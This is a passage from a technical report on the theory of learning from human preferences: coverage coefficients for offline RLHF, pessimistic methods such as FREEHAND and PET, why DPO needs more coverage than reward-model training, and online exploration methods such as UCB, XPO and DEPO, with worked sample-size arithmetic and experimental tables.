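$$C(\pi) = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

In the example, A accounts for 1,000 of the 2,004 comparisons with the reference, so a policy that always answers A has a coefficient of about 2. A policy that always answers C has a coefficient of 501. For a policy that always gives one answer, the data contain about n/C comparisons of that answer, where C is the coefficient, and the margin becomes √(C ln(20)/(2n)). As in many offline guarantees, halving the gap requires four times as many comparisons, and doubling the coefficient doubles the number needed.

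*Global coverage* requires the coefficient to be small for every possible policy, including the one that always answers C, so the example's global coefficient is 501. *Single-policy coverage* requires it to be small for one good policy, and the example's coefficient for A is 2. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) notes that a data source has global coverage if it gives every possible text a probability of at least 1/K, for some constant K. For a language model, the possible texts include all gibberish, so K would be enormous.

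Even single-policy coverage gets harder as answers get longer. Jiang and Xie show this for importance sampling, which evaluates a new policy by reweighting data from an old one. If each step is up to C times as likely under the new policy, a sequence of H steps can be C to the power H times as likely, and the number of samples needed grows at that rate. Over a hundred words, a ratio of 1.01 per word multiplies to 2.7, while a ratio of 1.1 multiplies to about 13,800. The method therefore suits only policies very close to the one that produced the data. In many reinforcement learning problems, better methods avoid this growth because different sequences of actions lead to the same situation. These methods help language models little, because different sequences of words produce different texts.

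Similarity between answers can help instead. Suppose a reward depends on two features of an answer, length and politeness, and their effects add up. Half the comparisons match a short polite answer against a short rude one, and the other half match a long rude answer against a short rude one. Nobody has compared a long polite answer, so its coefficient by the formula above is infinite. But the comparisons measure the effect of each feature, and adding the two effects gives the score of the missing answer. A coverage measure for such linear rewards asks how much the data vary in the direction of the answer in question:

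$$C_{\text{lin}} = \left\| \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(y_{\text{target}}) - \phi(y_{\text{ref}})\right] \right\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$$

Here φ is the list of an answer's features, Σ is the average of the products of the feature differences in the data, and the norm is large in directions where the data vary little. With the short rude answer as the reference, the long polite answer has a coefficient of 2. If raters had never seen a polite answer of any length, the coefficient would be infinite.

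### Guarantees from pessimism

Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023) were the first to prove a guarantee for learning from a fixed set of preferences, according to Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method fits a linear reward to the comparisons, draws a region of plausible rewards around the estimate, and plans pessimistically within that region. In Zhan and colleagues' account, the number of comparisons it needs is on the order of

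$$n = O\left(\frac{C_{\text{lin}}^2 \, e^{4BR} \, d \, \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

where d is the number of features, R limits the size of an answer's feature list, and B limits the size of the weights. The number of possible answers doesn't appear. What matters is the number of features, because each comparison teaches the model about every answer that shares them.

Zhan and colleagues extended the guarantee from linear rewards to general classes of reward functions, such as neural networks. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, finds the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable and keeps every function that explains them almost as well. For each policy, it then finds the smallest advantage over a reference policy under any of these functions, and it returns the policy for which this advantage is largest. The reference is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences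 between scores. Without it, an unfavorable function could lower every score by the same amount, making the worst case meaningless.

For any target policy π_tar, FREEHAND's policy satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{c \, C_r^2 \, \kappa^2 \, \log(M/\delta)}{n}}$$

where c is a fixed constant, M measures the size of the class of reward functions, κ depends on the range of rewards, and C_r is a coverage coefficient for the target policy. The coefficient compares two errors: how badly a candidate function can misjudge the target's advantage over the reference, and how badly it misjudges the pairs in the data. If every function that fits the data also judges the target correctly, C_r is small, even when the target gives answers that the data lack.

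The proof resembles the one for the three answers. With high probability, the algorithm keeps the true reward function, so the chosen policy's true advantage is at least as high as its worst-case advantage. That worst-case advantage is in turn at least as high as the target's. The target's worst-case advantage falls below its true advantage only to the extent that the remaining functions assign the target different advantages, and coverage limits those differences.

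When the reference policy is the source of the data, the theorem also ensures that the new policy is at least as good as that source. This is useful to a developer who doubts that the data cover a better policy.

Zhan and colleagues also proved lower bounds, which apply to every possible method. Let C be the largest ratio between the best policy's probability of a whole sequence and the data source's. For any method, some problem with that coefficient leaves an average gap of at least the order of

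$$\min\left\{C - 1, \; \sqrt{\frac{C-1}{n}}\right\}$$

With enough comparisons, this lower bound nearly matches FREEHAND's guarantee in its dependence on C and n, so no algorithm can remove the need for coverage. When C is 1, the data come from the best policy and the bound is zero.

Zhan and colleagues also consider tasks with several steps, where the data cover each step the best policy takes but not necessarily the whole sequence. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning, which observes a reward at every step, can learn from such data. But they prove that when people judge only whole sequences, the gap can stay above a constant no matter how many comparisons the dataset holds. Raters of language models usually judge whole answers, so the theorem is a reason to prefer datasets with complete good answers over ones that spread the parts of a good answer across many mediocre ones.

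These guarantees assume that the class of reward functions contains the true one, that rewards are bounded, and that the developer knows the formula linking scores to choices. Zhan and colleagues also acknowledge that searching for the best worst case is computationally hard in general, and they suggest turning the list of plausible functions into a penalty term as a feasible approximation.

### The price of a wide reward range

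The factor κ grows exponentially with the range of rewards. For the Bradley-Terry formula, with rewards between 0 and r_max,

$$\kappa = 2 + e^{r_{\max}} + e^{-r_{\max}}$$

At a range of 1, κ is about 5, and at a range of 5 it is about 150. The number of comparisons needed grows with κ squared, so the wider range requires about 875 times as many. Zhu, Jiao and Jordan's bound contains a similar factor, e^(4BR).

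The cause is that a comparison gives little information about the size of the quality gap when one answer is much better than the other. Score gaps of 0 and 1 produce win rates of 50% and 73%, and about 19 comparisons can tell them apart under a two-standard-error rule. Gaps of 5 and 6 produce win rates of 99.3% and 99.8%, and telling those apart takes about 1,500. The bound assumes that any pair might be that lopsided, but two answers from the same model are often close in quality, so far fewer comparisons may be needed than it suggests. The factor still explains why a dataset that pairs good answers with terrible ones gives little information about how good the good answers are.

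### Why DPO needs more coverage than a reward model

FREEHAND is hard to run, so developers use DPO or reinforcement learning against a reward model instead. Song and colleagues proved that these two methods need different amounts of coverage, although both start from the same objective and some early papers treated them as equivalent.

The guarantees assume that each method learns scores that are accurate on average over the starting model's answers, which is the most that training on such data can ensure. DPO's implied score for an answer is β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the starting model gives only the first two, and training leaves the implied scores of both 0.1 too low. The average squared error is only 0.01, and the DPO loss is unaffected because it depends only on the difference between the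 two scores. But lower implied scores mean lower probabilities. With β at 1, the first two answers together keep 90% of the probability, and the third, which nobody has evaluated, gets the remaining 10%. With β at 0.1, the third answer gets 63%.

The starting model never gives the third answer, so the KL penalty in the true objective is infinite. Song and colleagues conclude from this that DPO can't guarantee any performance without global coverage, and they prove the same for IPO. With global coverage, the gap is at most on the order of C_glo √ε, where C_glo is the global coefficient and ε is the average squared error of the implied scores.

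Reinforcement learning against a reward model avoids this failure because it applies the KL penalty to answers the policy actually gives. A policy that moved to the third answer would pay for it immediately. If the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, as they do when developers clip or normalize them, the trained policy can't drift too far:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

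The starting model has zero penalty, so the trained policy's penalty cannot exceed its gain in reward over that model, which is at most 2R′. The comparisons therefore only have to cover policies close enough to the starting model to keep the penalty within this limit. The gap is then at most on the order of C_KL √ε, where C_KL is the largest coefficient among those policies and never exceeds C_glo.

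| Method | What the comparisons must cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO and IPO | Every possible policy | An answer outside the data can receive probability unnoticed |
| Reinforcement learning against a reward model with a KL penalty | Every policy within a KL distance of 2R′/β | The coefficient can grow exponentially with that distance |
| Pessimistic planning, as in FREEHAND | One good policy | The search is computationally hard |

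The advantage of reward models in this theory depends on β. If scores range from −5 to 5 and β is 0.1, the limit on the divergence is 100. At the β of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, it would be 10,000, which restricts almost nothing. Song and colleagues point out that a small KL divergence doesn't ensure a small coefficient, because a policy can stay close on average and still make a few answers enormously more likely. They conjecture that a KL penalty alone can't match the single-policy guarantee of pessimism.

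Song and colleagues' worst-case result for DPO proves that a terrible policy can satisfy their accuracy assumption, but not that training will find it. Real language models also give every text some probability, so the penalty in the example would be large instead of infinite. If the starting model gave the third answer a probability of 10⁻²⁰, that answer alone would add about 4 to the KL divergence of a policy that gave it 10% of the time.

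The analysis also helps explain why training made the dataset's winning answers less likely in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Song and colleagues argue that this can be desirable when the best answer is missing from the data. DPO can shift probability from the recorded answers to a better one if the model generalizes from shared features, as in the example of length and politeness, but without such generalization it can shift probability to a bad answer.

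### HyPO: fixing the drift without new labels

Song and colleagues used the theory to design Hybrid Preference Optimization, or HyPO. At each step, the algorithm computes the usual DPO loss on a batch of recorded comparisons. The policy then generates new answers to the same prompts, and the algorithm uses these on-policy samples to estimate and penalize the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. Nobody scores the new answers and there is no reward model, so the collection of preference data remains offline.

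The first test used the summarization data of Stiennon and colleagues and small open models called Pythia, with GPT-4 as the judge. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
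| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO won more often than DPO while staying closer to the starting model, as the theory predicts. With five training passes over the data instead of one, DPO moved the larger model further from its starting point than HyPO did. HyPO's win rate was still below published results for PPO.

On general chat the gains were smaller. The team trained the last four layers of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, the model won 26.0% of comparisons before this training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO's extra samples kept it at 8.09.

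### When no set of scores fits the choices

All of these results assume that each answer has a hidden score, including those of Zhan and colleagues, who allow formulas other than Bradley-Terry's. Scores can't represent circular preferences. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three answers the same score and wrongly predict an even split on every pair.

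Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, replace the hidden score with a function P*(x, y₁, y₂), the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another. There may then be no single best answer, so they look for a policy that no rival can consistently beat, with a KL penalty on both policies. In the example, ignoring the penalty, that policy gives each answer a third of the time.

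As support, Ye and colleagues cite evidence of circular human choices and the roughly 70% accuracy of typical reward models. The accuracy figure is weak evidence, because raters would often disagree on close pairs even if the Bradley-Terry model were correct. In a more direct test, they used the same base model and data to train a reward model and a model that reads both answers together. On a public benchmark, the model that reads both answers judged reasoning more accurately (94.8% against 87.8% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model) and did about equally well on chat and safety.

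Their offline algorithm again keeps every preference function that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and plans for the worst of them. If the list of M candidate functions contains the true one, the gap is at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C \log(M/\delta)}{n}}$$

The gap now measures preference probabilities, apart from the KL terms. With a million candidate functions, δ at 0.05 and a coefficient of 1, a gap of 0.1 requires about 54,000 comparisons. A coefficient of 10 raises that to 540,000. Dropping the hidden score also makes the coverage condition stricter, because the data must cover the best policy paired with every possible rival, any of which might beat it. Ye and colleagues mention a refined analysis that weakens this condition.

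### Do language models meet the coverage condition?

Ye and colleagues doubt that their theorem applies to real language models. They note that in the training runs of Bai and colleagues, the policy's answers became on average more than e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times as likely as under the starting model. They also measured the KL divergence between two instruction-tuned models in Google's Gemma family, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters, and found an average of 456, which corresponds to a ratio of roughly 10¹⁹⁸. They conclude that the coverage coefficient "probably explodes" in practice and that a developer can't expect to learn the best policy from a fixed dataset. If the coefficient equaled even the smaller of these ratios, the example above would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ comparisons.

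The large ratios show that the easiest way to verify coverage fails, but not that coverage is missing. Ye and colleagues measured ratios of probabilities, while the coefficient in their theorem measures how much plausible preference functions disagree. Zhan and colleagues prove that a probability ratio is an upper bound on their own coefficient, and note that the coefficient can be much smaller. Two models may phrase the same advice differently, so each one's text is very improbable under the other, yet a reward model can judge both versions correctly. The long polite answer had an infinite ratio and a coefficient of 2. Nobody can verify coverage directly, because Zhan and colleagues' formula contains the raters' true reward.

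Offline training also works better than such a bound would suggest. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 60,000 prompts with fixed simulated judgments raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 4.6% to 9.4%. This gain doesn't measure how far the model remained from the best policy under the judge's preferences.

### Pessimism in practice

The KL penalty is already a rough form of pessimism, but it depends only on how unusual an answer is, not on how uncertain the reward model's score is. It can therefore be too weak when the reward model scores an unusual answer far too high, and too strong when the score is accurate.

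Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build pessimism into the reward model instead. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and adjusts it. In each round, a fixed base policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the current reward model picks its favorite. This procedure, often called best-of-n sampling, produces the answers that the model is most likely to have overrated. PET then updates the reward model r to reduce

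$$V_r(\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + w \cdot \mathcal{L}(r)$$

where V_r is a policy's average score under r, π_ref is a reference policy, 𝓛 is the usual loss on the recorded comparisons, and w is a weight. The first two terms lower the scores of the model's favorites relative to ordinary answers. The loss resists any reduction that would contradict the raters, so mainly the unsupported scores fall.

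Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling with the resulting reward model performs nearly as well as best-of-n sampling with any other reward function in the class, if the data cover the resulting policy. The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons and again grows exponentially with the reward range. The theorem doesn't cover PPO. In the theorem, w depends on the size of the dataset and the reward range, but the experiments used a fixed value from earlier work on DPO.

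They tested PET on summarization with a model of 1 billion parameters, and a larger language model judged the summaries against ones written by people. For the main test, they ran PPO against both the ordinary and the pessimistic reward model, with and without the KL penalty:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
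| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the penalty, PPO ruined the policy when it trained on the ordinary reward model but not when it trained on the pessimistic one. The last row also bears on Ye and colleagues' argument, because it shows that a policy with a large divergence can still give good answers. At a divergence of 114, the policy was far outside any useful limit on probability ratios, yet it performed as well as a policy at 9.2.

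Pessimism improved quality only slightly on this task. PET with PPO beat the standard method by 0.6 percentage points and DPO (38.8%) by 2 points. The benefit was clearer in a test where models continued movie reviews in a positive tone. PET scored 98.3% for positive sentiment, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 91.8% for PPO with the penalty. That test used about a quarter of the usual training data, and the same model supplied both the labels and the final score, so it matches the theory's assumptions more closely than human judgment does.

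Xu and colleagues also compared PET with RPO and χPO, two methods that build pessimism into DPO-style training, which had win rates of 34.0% and 39.2% on summarization. They left out InferenceTimePessimism, a 2025 method that applies pessimism while the model is answering, because its original experiments used 8,192 samples per prompt and Xu's team had the compute for only 64. All these results come from small models and automated judges, so it's unclear how much explicit pessimism would add to a well-tuned KL penalty on a large model with human raters.

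A better pessimistic method also can't make up for missing evidence. In the three-answer example, C's true win rate might be 90%, and an answer that good would win four out of four comparisons about two thirds of the time. The pessimistic rule would still choose A, and so would every further policy trained on the same data. If C won its next four comparisons too, the decision would change. An optimistic method with access to raters would collect more comparisons of C next, but a method limited to a fixed dataset can't.

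## What can be guaranteed when raters are queried during training?

When raters are available during training, the developer can collect comparisons that the existing data lack. The first dataset therefore no longer has to cover the best policy, but the developer has to use some comparisons on answers that may turn out to be bad. Theorists call this *exploration* and measure the resulting loss in answer quality as *regret*.

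### From regret to a number of comparisons

An online method works in rounds. In round t it has a policy π_t, asks raters about some answers, and uses their choices to produce the next policy. Its regret after T rounds is the total quality lost by not having used the best policy from the start:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) \right]$$

If a method learns nothing, it loses the same amount in every round, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. For good methods, regret grows roughly with the square root of T. For example, a regret bound of 20√T allows a total loss of 2,000 after 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.2 per round. After 40,000 rounds it allows 4,000, an average of 0.1 per round.

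Chen and colleagues show how such a bound becomes a sample complexity. Pick one of the T policies at random. Its expected gap to the best policy is the expected regret divided by T. A gap can't be negative, so the chance that it exceeds 1/δ times its average is at most δ. If the regret is at most c√T for some constant c, the chosen policy is therefore within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ when

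$$T = \frac{c^2}{\delta^2 \epsilon^2}$$

Halving the gap takes four times as many comparisons, as it does offline. The factor 1/δ² is large, reaching 400 at 95% confidence. Most practical algorithms avoid this factor by testing the saved policies on validation data and keeping the best one.

Regret counts every poor answer shown during training, which matters if the raters are also the product's users. If they are paid to read drafts, only the final policy matters, so a method can show them many bad answers.

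### Optimism with three answers

The classic way to keep regret low is the upper confidence bound algorithm, which dates from 1985. Suppose raters compare each of A candidate answers with the same reference answer. In each round the algorithm computes, for every candidate a,

$$\hat p_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(T^2/\delta)}{N_a}}$$

where p̂_a is the observed win rate and N_a the number of comparisons so far. It asks a rater about the candidate with the highest total, updates that candidate's numbers, and repeats. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, where pessimism would subtract a penalty of the same form.

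Choosing the candidate with the highest total loses nothing if that candidate is the best, and otherwise each new comparison shrinks its bonus until another candidate overtakes it. Chen and colleagues prove that a candidate whose true win rate is Δ below the best stops being chosen after about 8 ln(T²/δ)/Δ² comparisons, because twice its bonus is then smaller than Δ. Each of those comparisons loses Δ, so the total loss from choosing that candidate is proportional to 1/Δ. The algorithm therefore drops much worse answers quickly and spends most of its comparisons on answers that are nearly as good as the best.

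In the previous section's example, the optimistic rule would select answer C, which had won 4 of 4 comparisons. If C truly wins half the time, the rule would return to A after about 80 comparisons, when C's upper bound falls below A's upper bound of 0.64. Those comparisons would yield about eight fewer wins than choosing A each time. Separating the two intervals would take about 400 comparisons, because C's upper bound would have to fall below A's lower bound of 0.56. If C truly wins 90% of the time, the rule would keep choosing it and gain 0.3 in win rate over A from then on.

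The general guarantee is much looser than this arithmetic. The expected regret is at most

$$8\sqrt{A\,T \ln(T^2/\delta)}$$

which, apart from the logarithm, no algorithm can improve on in the worst case. With three candidates and δ at 0.05, the bound ensures an average loss of 0.1 only after about 570,000 rounds. Bounds like this one show how cost grows with the number of candidates and the accuracy required. They are poor estimates of how many labels to buy.

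### Exploring through features

Raters almost never see the same answer from a language model twice, so a method can't count comparisons per answer. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, count evidence per feature instead. They assume a linear reward with d known features φ(x, y). The uncertainty about the score gap between two answers is then proportional to

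$$u(y_1, y_2) = \sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}, \qquad \psi = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2), \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s \psi_s^\top$$

where the sum runs over all past comparisons and λ is a constant that keeps V invertible.

Suppose the features are length and politeness, λ is 1, and raters have compared a short polite answer with a short rude one 100 times. The uncertainty is 0.10 for a difference in politeness and 1.00 for a difference in length, so the next question should be about length. After 100 comparisons of a long rude answer with a short rude one, both uncertainties are 0.10. The uncertainty for comparing a long polite answer with a short rude one is then 0.14, although raters have never compared those two.

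The algorithm of Xiong and colleagues repeats four steps:

1. Fit the reward model to all comparisons so far.
2. Compute the best policy under that reward model, with the usual KL penalty.
3. Find a second policy, called the enhancer, whose answers differ from the first policy's where uncertainty is greatest. The KL divergence between the two policies, multiplied by β, must not exceed the uncertainty, so the enhancer can move far only where there is much to learn.
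4. Draw one answer from each policy for each of m new prompts, have raters compare the pairs, and add the results to the data.

The guarantee covers only the first policy. The enhancer's answers can be bad without weakening the bound, so the method suits paid raters better than live users.

With a linear reward, the algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{d^2 \kappa^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

comparisons, where κ is the factor that grows exponentially with the reward range. The bound contains no coverage coefficient, so the algorithm can start with no data at all.

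The theorem also gives the number of times the policy has to change, which bears on the choice between batched and online collection. Training takes about d ln d batches of dκ²/ε² comparisons each, so greater accuracy requires larger batches but not more of them. The number of batches is limited because a comparison in a direction of high uncertainty reduces the uncertainty there. With d features, this can happen only about d ln d times before a batch has no highly uncertain comparisons, and the policy used for that batch is close to the best.

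With 10 features, a reward range of 1 and a target gap of 0.1, the formulas give 36 batches of about 26,000 comparisons, or about 930,000 in total, ignoring unknown constants. With 512 features, they give about 4,300 batches. Bai and colleagues used about five weekly rounds and Llama 2 used 14 stages, so the theorem covers their schedules only if a few features determine what raters prefer. Xiong and colleagues consider this plausible for simple qualities such as sentiment or politeness, which small models can judge accurately.

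### Why sampling from the current policy isn't enough

Many online methods explore only through random sampling from the current policy. Online DPO, for example, draws two answers from that policy, has them labeled, and trains on all the comparisons collected so far. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster et al., 2024) proves that this passive exploration can fail.

An answer may be 1 point better than the usual one even though the starting model gives it only once in a million samples. With β at 0.01, the penalty for always giving it is 0.01 × ln(1,000,000), or 0.14. This is less than the 1 point gained, so the best policy gives it almost every time. But a policy that still samples like the starting model shows it to a rater only about once in 500,000 comparisons of two answers. With a smaller β, even rarer answers can be worth switching to.

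For a problem with only two answers, Xie and colleagues show that there is a starting model for which online DPO stays at least 1/8 below the best value, with constant probability, for as long as

$$T \le \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and about 36 billion at β = 0.005. The same holds for DPO on a fixed dataset and for DPO in large batches. Fresh samples helped in Tang and colleagues' experiments, but they don't help here because they all come from the same narrow range.

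The remedy, exploratory preference optimization or XPO, changes one line of online DPO. Each comparison sets one answer from the current policy against one from the starting model, and training minimizes

$$\alpha \sum_{i} \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{(i)}(\pi)$$

where ỹᵢ is the starting model's answer in comparison i and α sets the strength of exploration. The first term makes answers that the starting model has already given less likely.

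This works as optimism because, in the formula behind DPO, an answer's reward equals β log(π*/π_ref) plus V(x). V(x) depends only on the prompt and is the best value any policy can reach on it, penalty included. If past comparisons fix an ordinary answer's reward, lowering that answer's probability means assuming a higher V(x), that is, that something better exists elsewhere. The DPO loss keeps this assumption consistent with raters' past judgments. The lost probability goes to other answers, which raters judge next.

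DPO's drift toward untested answers is dangerous on fixed data but useful when raters are queried during training, because a rater sees such an answer within a few rounds.

### What XPO's guarantee replaces coverage with

Xie and colleagues prove that XPO comes within ε of the best policy after a number of comparisons on the order of

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}} \ln |\Pi|}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu} \; \max_{\pi \in \Pi,\, x,\, y} \; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

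times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range. Π is the set of policies that training can reach. The coefficient C_cov, called coverability, is the coverage coefficient of the best data source that anyone could have chosen, not of the source that the developer happens to have.

In the three-answer example, a source that gave each answer a third of the time would have a global coefficient of 3 instead of 501, so coverability is 3. XPO therefore needs enough data to explore three answers, however lopsided the first dataset was.

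Xie and colleagues call their result a strict improvement over offline guarantees. This is true of guarantees that require global coverage, because coverability is never larger than the global coefficient. It need not be true of guarantees for pessimistic methods. If A is the best of the three answers, the coefficient that matters for those methods is 2, which is less than the coverability of 3.

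Coverability can also be very large. It is at most the number of policies in Π, because an equal mixture of N policies gives every answer at least 1/N of the probability that any one of them gives it. It is also at most the number of possible answers, which for 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 is about 10⁴⁷⁰. Nobody knows how far below these limits the true value for a language model lies. XPO's guarantee therefore depends on an unmeasured property of the model, although it does not depend on the first dataset.

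Earlier work had proved parts of this result. Research on dueling bandits studied the simplest form of the problem, where a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. Later work on preference-based reinforcement learning covered tasks with a small number of situations, then linear rewards, then general classes of functions. Xie and colleagues judge that nobody can faithfully implement the general algorithms, including the online method of Ye and colleagues. A broader version of XPO's theorem matches the guarantees of those algorithms for tasks such as writing text, where each word leads to a known next state. For methods that explore passively, the bounds still grow as the starting model's coverage gets worse.

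### A bound that adapts to the data

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that bonuses such as XPO's are hard to estimate from limited data, and that a policy may therefore abandon a promising kind of answer after a few unlucky comparisons. Their method, DEPO, adds the feature-based uncertainty u to the training objective, which gives a larger bonus to pairs that differ in ways raters have rarely judged.

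They measure preference regret, which counts lost win probability instead of lost reward. Without further assumptions, DEPO's regret is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{T}\,\ln M + e^{O(S)}\, d\sqrt{T}$$

where M is the number of candidate reward functions and S limits the size of the feature weights. If the comparisons also vary by at least γ in every feature direction, the second term becomes

$$e^{O(S)}\sqrt{d}\left(\sqrt{\frac{T}{\gamma}} + \frac{1}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

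Zhang and colleagues' own assumptions contradict their claim that this guarantee adapts to the difficulty of the task and can be tighter than the worst case. They require each feature difference ψ to have a length of at most 1, so its variation, summed over all d directions, is at most 1. If the variation in every direction is at least γ, then γ is at most 1/d, and √(dT/γ) is at least d√T. The adaptive bound is therefore never of a smaller order than the general one. With the experiments' 512 features, the extra term √d/γ² is at least about 6 million, which exceeds d√T until T passes about 130 million.

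The usual proof technique also suggests that regret should be low under the opposite condition, when answers differ in only a few directions, because there is less to learn and uncertainty falls faster.

The flaw is in the interpretation of the theorem and does not affect the bonus itself. In the experiments, DEPO's comparisons spread over more feature directions, with an effective dimension of 0.81 of the maximum, against 0.75 for XPO and 0.73 for repeated DPO. On prompts like those in training, DEPO's final win rate was 74.1% when α, which controls the amount of exploration, was set to the theorem's choice of the square root of T. Doubling α lowered the win rate to 72.4%, about the same as the 72.5% for repeated DPO without a bonus. A reward model supplied the judgments in these tests.

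The online guarantees now compare as follows, with logarithms omitted:

| Method | Comparisons for a gap of ε | What the guarantee relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bounds | A/ε² | A separate candidate answers |
| Exploring algorithm of Xiong and colleagues | d²κ²/ε² | A linear reward on d known features |
| XPO | C_cov ln\|Π\|/ε², times a reward-range factor | A set of policies that one data source could cover |
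| DEPO | (ln M + e^{O(S)} d)²/ε² | A linear reward on known features; the gap is in win probability |

### Starting from an existing dataset

Most developers start with some comparisons. Llama 2's developers started with about 1.5 million public ones, collected about 1.4 million more, and kept the public ones in the training mixture throughout. Xiong and colleagues call this hybrid learning and analyze a simpler version of their algorithm for it. The first answer in each pair still comes from a policy optimized on all the data so far, but the second always comes from a fixed reference policy, usually the starting model. This version has no enhancer and does not need to estimate uncertainty.

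The resulting gap has two parts. One shrinks as the batches grow, and the other depends on how well the old and new comparisons together cover the difference between the best policy and the reference. As training improves the policy, its answers become more like the best policy's, so the new comparisons should cover that difference better than the old ones.

The explicit version of the bound assumes that the old data already cover the best policy to some degree, and it does not count any coverage that the new data add. The case for new comparisons therefore rests on an argument about typical cases. If the old data contain none of the best policy's answers, the simple version can fail in the same way as passive exploration, and the developer needs the enhancer. XPO also accepts existing comparisons of the starting model's answers without losing its guarantee.

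### Choosing every question before asking any

The uncertainty formula u depends on the features of past pairs but not on the raters' choices, so a developer with a linear reward can plan all the comparisons in advance. The developer generates varied answers, repeatedly adds the pair with the greatest uncertainty to a list, and sends the whole list to raters once. Theorists call this reward-free or *reward-agnostic exploration*, because the developer gathers varied data before learning what people want. Xiong and colleagues mention a 2023 algorithm of this kind among the advances in online RLHF, but this report counts the approach as offline collection with actively chosen pairs, because people make all their judgments before the policy trains.

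If all comparisons are planned in advance, the developer waits for raters only once and can reuse the same pairs for another goal, such as harmlessness instead of helpfulness. But the plan can't react to early results. Suppose there are 100 candidate answers, of which one is best, one is 0.05 worse and 98 are 0.5 worse. The number of comparisons needed to rule out an answer is proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is its gap from the best answer. That is 400 units for the second-best answer and 4 for each of the others. A method that drops bad answers as it goes needs about 400 units for each of the top two and 4 for each of the rest, or about 1,200 in total. A plan that gives every answer the same number of comparisons needs 400 units for each, or 40,000 in total.

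This saving depends on some answers being obviously better than others. If all 100 were about equally good, early results would rule out very few, and collecting all the ratings at once would cost little more.

### When does asking during training need fewer labels?

Chen and colleagues give an online and an offline bound for the same problem: A candidates with unknown average scores between 0 and 1, and a noisy score for each trial. They state the constants, which makes a direct comparison possible. Online, the average loss per round is at most 8√(A ln(T²/δ)/T) in expectation. Offline, the pessimistic rule's loss is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

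$$4\sqrt{\frac{C^* \ln(4A/\delta)}{N}}$$

where N is the number of recorded trials and C* is 1 divided by the best candidate's share of them. If the logarithms are set aside, the two bounds are equal when C* is 4A. For 100 candidates, a target loss of 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the full formulas give:

| Best candidate's share of the fixed data | C* | Trials needed offline | Trials needed online |
|---|---|---|---|
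| 1 in 2 | 2 | 29,000 | 24 million |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1.4 million | 24 million |
| 1 in 1,600 | 1,600 | 23 million | 24 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 144 million | 24 million |
| Absent | Infinite | No guarantee | 24 million |

The exact crossover point reflects loose constants and a larger logarithm in the online bound, which better algorithms can remove. The guarantees also differ in kind, since one bounds an average and the other holds with 95% probability. The dependence on A and C* is more reliable, because lower bounds show that neither is avoidable in the worst case. This dependence puts the true crossover at a coefficient of order A, the value for a dataset that covers all candidates equally.

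These bounds concern numerical scores. For comparisons, Xiong and colleagues provide both sides under the same assumptions: a linear reward, the Bradley-Terry model and the same KL penalty. Their offline bound implies a need for about dκ²C_lin²/ε² comparisons, where C_lin is the coverage measure for linear rewards. Their exploring algorithm needs about d²κ²/ε². The reward-range factor cancels, and online collection needs fewer labels when

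$$C_{\text{lin}}^2 > d$$

up to constants and logarithms. A dataset designed to cover every feature as evenly as possible has a squared coefficient of at most d, so the crossover again lies at evenly spread data.

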